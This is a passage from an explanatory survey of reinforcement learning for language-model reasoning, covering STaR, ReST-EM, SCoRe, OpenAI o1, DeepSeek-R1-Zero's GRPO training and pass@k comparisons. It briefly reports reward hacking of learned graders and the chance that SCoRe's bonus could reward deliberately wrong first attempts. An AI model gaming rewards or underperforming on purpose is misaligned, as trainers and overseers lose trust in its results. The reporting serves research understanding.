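In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted expert iteration to GPT-J, a small open language model with six billion weights. They had thousands of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and a handful of worked examples to put in the prompt. GPT-J wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the chains that reached the right answer, trained the original model on them, and used the improved model to produce the next batch.

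The model learns nothing in this loop from problems it never solves. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the correct answers to those problems as hints and asked for reasoning that led to them. In one example, the question is where you put grapes just before checking out, "grocery cart" is marked as correct, and the reasoning is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if the model had produced it unaided.

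The arithmetic experiment comes closest to the progress that Patel's Believer later predicted. GPT-J initially solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, it learned in stages, doing poorly at each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once and solved 32% of two-digit sums after one round. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of all the sums, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers without any working.

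Gains on ordinary language were smaller but still clear. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% after training to answer directly, 68.8% after STaR without hints, and 72.5% after STaR with hints. The last score nearly matched that of a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints, and hints added another 0.6 points.

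It is harder to tell how much of this was better reasoning, because the filter checks only the answer. If GPT-J either knew the answer to a CommonsenseQA question or guessed at random, a score of 36.6% would mean that it knew about 21% of the answers and that more than 40% of the chains that passed the filter did so by luck. Real guesses aren't purely random, but Zelikman and colleagues did find bad reasoning behind correct answers. Some chains merely stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. However, when people compared chains from before and after training on questions the model got right both times, they tended to prefer the later ones.

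The starting model also had to succeed occasionally. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. In these experiments, sampling more varied attempts instead of giving hints produced more correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained by the basic loop without hints.

Researchers still use STaR as a standard of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as its main iterative baseline and reports that it often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Others have extended the method. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes sampling and checking whole reasoning strategies, and Quiet-STaR has a model generate thoughts while it reads ordinary text.

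### Diminishing rounds

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on much harder problems, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The model made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each programming problem. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and retrained the base model on them. They left out STaR's hint step because in early trials it produced many more solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning.

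ReST-EM improved test scores by about six percentage points in both mathematics and programming. It also did better than training on human-written solutions, even when the researchers used just one solution per problem from each source. They suspect that a model learns more easily from text like what it would write itself.

Most of the benefit came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score. Scores on the training problems kept rising steadily, so the model was increasingly fitting those particular problems. The extra rounds did help on MATH, where a single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%. But the results look very different from the steady improvement that Patel's Believer predicted. Here the problems didn't get harder as the model improved, and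 the smaller problem set stopped being useful sooner.

The trained model also beat the base model at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tested, usually by the widest margin when each model had a single attempt. Gains were largest on problems that the base model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This is good evidence that practice helps a model succeed more often on problems it can already sometimes solve, but much weaker evidence that practice lets it solve problems it previously couldn't.

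### Asking models to correct themselves

These experiments rewarded correct answers without testing whether a model could notice its own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested that ability in four models not specially trained for it. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

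Earlier studies had reported impressive gains from this procedure, but they used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The rule makes improvement almost inevitable. If the model had made two different random guesses among the four remaining options on each question it first got wrong, its score would have reached about 88%.

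Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of review. On GSM8K, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The models changed too many correct answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that someone who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there.

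That request was somewhat leading. Huang and colleagues also tried neutral wording on two of the models, and the scores still fell, though with one version of the wording GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K, or one question out of 200. The newer models were evidently better at keeping a correct answer. None of them gained from the review, which counts against the Believer's claim that models are better at judging reasoning than at producing it, at least for the models of 2023.

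Scores rose when Huang and colleagues used the extra computing for independent attempts instead. On GSM8K, a vote among nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, compared with 83.0% for a debate in which copies of the model also produced nine answers.

### Training self-correction

In September 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training could turn the loss into a gain. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each MATH problem. Before the second attempt, an instruction told the model that there might be an error in its solution, without revealing whether there was. These were the results on 500 test problems, with every figure a percentage of all the problems:

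| Training | Right at first | Right at second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections (STaR) | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with correct answers left correct | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe, the new RL method | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

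Imitation failed in different ways depending on the examples. A model that saw only successful corrections learned to change answers too readily. When the examples included correct answers that stayed correct, the model became very cautious and rarely corrected anything. Models trained on a fixed set of examples learned to correct the old model's mistakes but became worse at correcting their own during training.

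Ordinary RL avoids that last problem because the model trains on its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, the model soon stopped changing its answers. It could earn the same reward by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, so the reward did not favour learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. Training first rewards good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to what the base model would write, which keeps a supply of mistakes to fix. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

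bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the bonus adds 2 points for fixing a wrong answer, subtracts 2 for spoiling a right one, and adds nothing if the result is unchanged. A mistake followed by a correction therefore totals 3 points over both attempts, compared with 2 for two right answers. A model could in principle exploit this by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

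The effect of self-correction on accuracy rose from −11.2 to +4.4 points, mostly because the trained model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of answers that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. The second figure slightly understates the improvement, because the trained model made fewer mistakes on its first attempt. It fixed 14.5% of those mistakes, up from about 10% before training. In one case it first gave 1 as the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On its second attempt it replaced 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and correctly got 3.

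The gain in correction itself was clearer in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, and it fixed almost twice as many programs as it had before training. The improvement in correction therefore carried over to new problems, although these were also programming problems.

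Revising solutions could also use extra computing more effectively than generating more independent ones. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and having the model revise each one raised it by 10.5. But Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise only once, and always in response to an instruction, so it never had to decide when to stop and check its work.

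## Full-scale training runs: OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In September 2024, the same month as Kumar and colleagues' paper, OpenAI announced o1, a model that revises its work within one long chain of thought without being told to. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits large-scale RL with teaching the model to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one isn't working. Aschenbrenner had hoped for roughly these habits three months earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model and described the training in enough detail for other researchers to try it.

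### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI published test scores, two graphs and several complete chains of thought from an early version called o1-preview. It did not disclose the RL algorithm, the training problems, the graders, the model's size or the amount of computing. Users of o1 saw only a model-written summary of its reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the raw reasoning partly for user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation, which it thought would work only if training did not push the model to make the reasoning look acceptable.

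The best-known scores come from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which gives strong high-school students 15 questions with numerical answers. GPT-4o was OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model.

| Model and method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt per problem | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts according to a learned scoring function | 93% |

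(An appendix to the announcement puts GPT-4o's score for a single attempt slightly lower, at 9.3%.)

Only the 74% score measures how well o1 reasons in a single attempt. The 93% score also depends on a second model that picked out good attempts, and suggests that this second model sometimes recognized a right answer that was not the most common one. This partly supports the Believer's claim that judging is easier than producing, though only for problems with definite answers. Selection mattered in programming too. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. Choosing those 50 at random from the programs it wrote would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

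The two graphs plot o1's AIME accuracy against the computing used for RL and for answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the computing axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before. The gains continued over the whole range shown, whereas Singh and colleagues had found most of the benefit of practice in the first round. The graphs don't give the actual amounts of computing, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much an extra point required.

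The improvement over GPT-4o was uneven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, compared with GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% in biology, compared with 61.6%. When OpenAI asked human trainers to compare anonymous responses to difficult open-ended prompts, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. This is consistent with the Skeptic's claim that practice works best where a grader can check the answer, but it's hard to be more definite because OpenAI did not reveal which subjects the model had practised.

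### How DeepSeek set up the R1-Zero run

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, September 2025) describes two models built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero learned to reason by RL alone, while R1, the version meant for the public, went through several further stages. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds a supplement with costs, data and failed experiments.

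Developers usually train a base model to imitate written solutions before they start RL. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. Its researchers suspected that imitating human solutions would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave out the checking and reconsidering they did along the way.

Every training question came in the same short template. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who first "thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. It specifies separate pairs of tags for the reasoning and the answer, then gives the question, and the model continues from there. It contains no advice about checking work or considering alternatives, so if those habits appeared, they could not have come from instructions in the prompt.

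A set of fixed rules then scored each attempt:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the answer key and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. Attempts that put their reasoning inside the tags also earned a format reward of equal weight, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically, and they avoided neural networks as graders because, in their experience, long training runs with such graders led to reward hacking.

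### How GRPO turns scores into learning

DeepSeek's training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the RL term for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the language model.) For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

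Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Suppose that 4 of them are correct and that all 16 follow the format, so the format reward is the same for all and cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other results give these advantages:

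| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success among 15 failures is reinforced very strongly, as the argument of Patel's Believer requires. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the software has to treat the result as 0. The model learns nothing from those attempts, even if one of them went wrong only in the last line.

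The advantages enter a larger formula, which training tries to make as large as possible:

J(θ) = average over questions of (1/G) Σ_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ]

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log[π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q)] − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is a question, o_i is the i-th attempt at it, and G is the number of attempts, in this case 16.
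- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the current model would write o_i in response to q.
- π_old is the slightly older version of the model that actually wrote the attempts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and then updated the weights 16 times, using 512 attempts for each update, so the model kept moving away from the version that had produced its training material. The ratio ρ_i keeps track of this. A ratio of 1.5 means that the attempt is now 50% more likely than when the model wrote it.
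- ε limits how much one batch can change the model. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Taking the minimum means that a correct attempt earns no further credit once its ratio passes 1 + ε.
- π_ref is a reference copy of the model, and D_i is a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is 0 if the two models give the attempt the same probability, and about 0.19 if the current model finds it twice as likely.
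- β sets the weight of that penalty. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from the base model over the whole run.

The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. This is particularly difficult for long reasoning, since the model may later reject what it has written so far. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. When DeepSeek compared the two on the MATH dataset with a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was needing less computing and tuning.

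### What happened during training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues report this as 1.6 passes through the training questions, which would imply about 208,000 questions. The supplement lists only 80,000 to 90,000 for reasoning, so the model may have trained on each one more often.

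During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The starting score suggests that the model already solved enough problems for training to have correct answers to reward. DeepSeek-V3, which the company had made from the same base model with more conventional methods, scored 39.2%, so R1-Zero's single-attempt score was 38.7 points higher.

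Accuracy on the easier levels of the MATH dataset quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Some of these problems, or close variants, may have appeared in the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution, but this filter can't catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a useful check because it took place after the training. R1 solved 75% of its problems and o1 solved 80%.

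R1-Zero's responses also grew, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The format reward did not depend on length, so the model wrote more either because longer attempts were more often correct or because of some side effect of the algorithm. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length rose sharply. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably been holding the model back. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the new limit caused the jump, although elsewhere they attribute the growth in thinking time entirely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". The gradual growth before step 8,200 is better evidence for their view.

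In the most famous moment of the run, an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squared both sides twice and reached an equation in x⁴. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Checking at this point was sensible because squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four real solutions to the equation in x⁴ solves the original. But the published excerpt ends soon afterwards, with the model squaring both sides again, so it doesn't show whether going back helped.

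The researchers looked for the same habit across the whole run by counting words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", which became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Some of this increase may reflect longer responses, and the last rise came around the time the length limit changed. A word count also doesn't show whether a check found an error or just filled space. Finding out whether the base model already had these habits requires a direct comparison of the two models.

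### Methods that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek also tried tree search, which had been essential to AlphaGo Zero. The model split its answers into parts, and a search explored different continuations, guided by a second network that estimated their value. There were far too many continuations to explore them all, so the researchers limited how far the search could branch, but it then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train the second network well enough for the model to keep improving through its own searches.

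*DeepSeek-R1* reports that process rewards did no better. The researchers had difficulty defining a single step of general reasoning, judging whether a step was correct, and stopping the model from exploiting the network that did the judging. They found such networks useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computing during large-scale RL.

R1-Zero therefore learned by the Believer's simpler method of sampling complete attempts, and it could explore alternatives only within the text of each attempt.

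### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The model also followed instructions badly. On IF-Eval, a test of whether responses obey explicit requirements, it scored 46.6%, compared with 58.6% for the base model and 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Training on problems with checkable answers had evidently made the model worse at following instructions, which that training did not reward.

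DeepSeek dealt with this by starting again from the base model and alternating imitation with RL:

1. R1-Zero solved thousands of problems, and the researchers kept correct, readable solutions. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate them, which produced a model called Dev1.
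2. Dev1 went through RL much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. The result was Dev2.
3. The base model learned to imitate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, most of them from the previous stage, and 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. This produced Dev3.
4. Dev3 went through 1,700 more steps of RL on a mixture of tasks. Networks that predict human preferences supplied part of the reward, but only for the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The result was R1.

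The table gives the scores at each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RL on reasoning problems raised Dev1's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% but hardly changed its ability to follow instructions. Most of the improvement in open-ended responses came in the last stage, which rewarded such responses directly. These results suggest that practising mathematics and code only weakly improves responses to other kinds of request. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on two difficult tests, with 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond and 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

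The first stage also explains why R1's reasoning sounds human. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, but DeepSeek had its annotators use "I" because users find that more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that this vivid style comes mostly from the company's design choices and does not indicate human-like intelligence.

R1 learned to write more reasoning for harder problems. It solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems, more than 18,000 on the hardest, and fewer than 100 to answer 1 + 1. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the competition problems with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a vote among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than one R1 answer but barely improved the score, so R1's advantage doesn't come merely from producing more text. The researchers admit that R1 still sometimes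 reasons for too long about simple questions.

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training by assuming that a specialized chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000, which is about four cents per attempt. R1 and the data for its imitation stages added $92,000, bringing the total to $294,000. That total omits the cost of pretraining the model they started from. The cost table also does not list the earlier experiments on a smaller model that are mentioned in the supplement.

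### What other training runs add

R1-Zero settles one of the disputes from 2023 and 2024 by showing that a large base model can go from solving a few competition problems to solving most of them without imitating any worked solutions during RL. The model also gets better at problems outside its training set. Without a second run that differs in only one respect, it is unclear why this happens, or which of the base model, the questions, the algorithm and the length limit were essential.

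DeepSeek tried RL on different base models. In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no meaningful gain on AIME, and their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights all improved substantially. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, also improved. After about 10,000 steps of RL it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. Its developers released it in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have learned to reason from o1's output. That is harder to rule out for DeepSeek-V3-Base, because its pretraining text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models.

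For a smaller model, however, DeepSeek found that distillation worked better than RL. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, trained only to imitate 800,000 samples produced largely with R1's training pipeline, reached 72.6%. Distillation transferred much of what the larger model had gained, but it required training that larger model first.

Other groups soon changed the algorithm and the rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists successful projects that used PPO or newer algorithms instead of GRPO, and several that rewarded only accuracy, so neither GRPO nor the format reward can be essential. The listed training sets range from about 40,000 to 130,000 problems. Some of these projects started with models already trained to imitate R1. They show that further RL helps such models, but they don't test the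 claim, based on R1-Zero, that a base model can learn without imitation.

The replications also revealed a problem with response length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in GRPO and corrected it, which let models reason with fewer tokens. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

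Some versions of GRPO can accidentally encourage longer responses because they average each attempt's advantage over its own tokens. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000, so the model can drift toward long wrong answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied the R1-Zero method to a variety of open base models, avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight. Because the algorithm itself can lengthen responses, longer responses are weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy also rises.

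Attempts that run past the length limit cause a related problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that when these attempts were left out of training, the model wrote longer responses, which took as much extra time to generate as the change had saved. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that generating attempts already takes up most of the time and energy of RL for the same models.

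### How the recipe had changed by 2026

Developers of open-weight models now use RL in several stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training first by imitation, then with RL on reasoning, on tasks that require tools and many actions, and on general conversation, in that order. Each stage can damage what the model learned in an earlier one, as R1-Zero's poor instruction-following had suggested, so GLM-5's developers finish with distillation from the models produced in the earlier stages.

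DeepSeek went further in the same direction with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It used RL, specifically GRPO, to train separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then combined more than ten of them into one model by a method called on-policy distillation. The combined model writes an attempt, a specialist computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the specialist's. As in RL, the model learns from text it wrote itself, but it gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives it one score for a whole attempt.

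The training problems have changed even more than the algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains from this phase to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks. Many are programming tasks that AI agents build from real software projects. One agent chooses a starting point and decides what a solution must do, another prepares the files and tests, several attempt the task, and an inspector looks for mistakes and loopholes. A further agent repairs any task that fails inspection or proves too easy or too hard. This process supplies new problems of suitable difficulty as the model improves, which the fixed lists in earlier experiments could not do. This explanation for the gains is DeepSeek's own judgment, but scores on programming tests kept rising as the company used more computing power for RL.

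Rewards often remain very simple. One stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, trains a model to use software tools on about 2,000 tasks. A program inspects the state of the server when the model finishes and gives 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. By step 68, the success rate rose from 35.0% to 42.8% on one test of tool use and from 74.0% to 83.8% on a set of retail customer-service tasks. Scores did not fall on the mathematics and science tests that the developers monitored. The run was much smaller than R1-Zero's and started from a model that had already been through other RL stages.

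Developers also no longer leave the length of the reasoning to chance. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek gives the model a requested effort level b, from 1 to 100, and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = the smaller of C_max and k(b) × (reasoning tokens / reference length)

k(b) = k₀ × exp[−(b − b_min) / τ]

C_max is the largest permitted penalty, k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and τ controls how quickly the rate falls as the requested effort rises. Raising b by τ reduces the rate to about 37% of its previous value. The algorithm compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so a short correct solution earns a higher reward than a long one at low effort, but length matters much less at high effort. In R1-Zero's training, a group of attempts that were all correct had no effect. With this penalty, the shorter solutions in such a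 group still earn higher rewards, so the model learns to reach the same answer with less text.

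## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

R1-Zero may have learned to solve new problems during training, or it may have learned to do reliably what the base model did only occasionally. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving the base and trained versions of a model hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. They have also gone through solutions token by token to find where the trained model differs from the base model.

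### How pass@k works

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Pass@k for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the score for the test is the average of the two:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
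| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores nine times as high as the base model, but from 14 attempts onward the base model is ahead. The trained model is more reliable, but the base model has better coverage, meaning it can solve more of the problems at least once.

Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually run a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

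pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 128 attempts is correct, the estimate for pass@16 is 16/128, or 12.5%.

### Base models that catch up

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models from several open projects:

| Subject | Starting models | RL projects | Tests |
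|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; a 14B model distilled from R1 | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RL, as R1-Zero did. The others had some further training before RL. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and usually made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

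The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, a trained model that led by nearly 30 points with one attempt still lost its lead. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

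Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems. These are the results of one GRPO run on 821 similar problems that the model had not practised:

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-attempt score (pass@1) and barely reduced coverage (pass@256). The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Five other algorithms, including PPO, gave broadly similar results. On the easier MATH500, however, models trained with all six algorithms had slightly higher coverage than the base model, so the reversal is a strong tendency with exceptions.

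A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. Of the six clear cases for each model, the base model had valid reasoning for five and the trained model for four. Programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

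The AIME check covers only a handful of problems, and one published example is less convincing than it looks. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model reaches a negative number, writes that there must be an error, and tries again until it gets the right answer, 73. Yue and colleagues present this as a correct solution, but the final derivation gives the sum of the four ownership totals as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the answer is right only because the two errors cancel. The example is better evidence that a base model can notice an impossible result and start over without RL.

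To find out whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity. This is the pretraining loss for a text, divided by its number of tokens T and turned back from a logarithm:

perplexity = exp(loss / T)

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" used perplexity to measure how well a base model predicted solutions written by the same model after RL. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. On two AIME problems, the base model found the trained model's solutions about as predictable as the more predictable of its own. The paper concluded that RL had added no new reasoning paths.

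Perplexity is an average, so it can barely change when the base model is very unlikely to choose one decisive token. If a base model gives each token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.111. If one token's probability is 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.119, but the base model is 900 times less likely to write that solution. The perplexity result therefore shows that the trained model's text is, on average, likely under the base model, but not that the base model would often make the same decisions.

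Distillation gave a different result. A 7B model trained to imitate R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new patterns learned from R1, whereas RL depends on solutions the model finds itself. They argue that a language model has far more options to explore than AlphaGo Zero did, so it has to rely on pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding. In their view, this reliance also keeps the model's attempts close to what it learned in pretraining.

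### Why coverage falls

RL can lose rare solutions even when they are correct. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, analysed a simplified case in which each response is a single token. A model gives every option v a score z(v), and a higher score means a higher probability π(v). The average change in the score from one update is

Δz(v) = η π(v) × [A(v) − average advantage]

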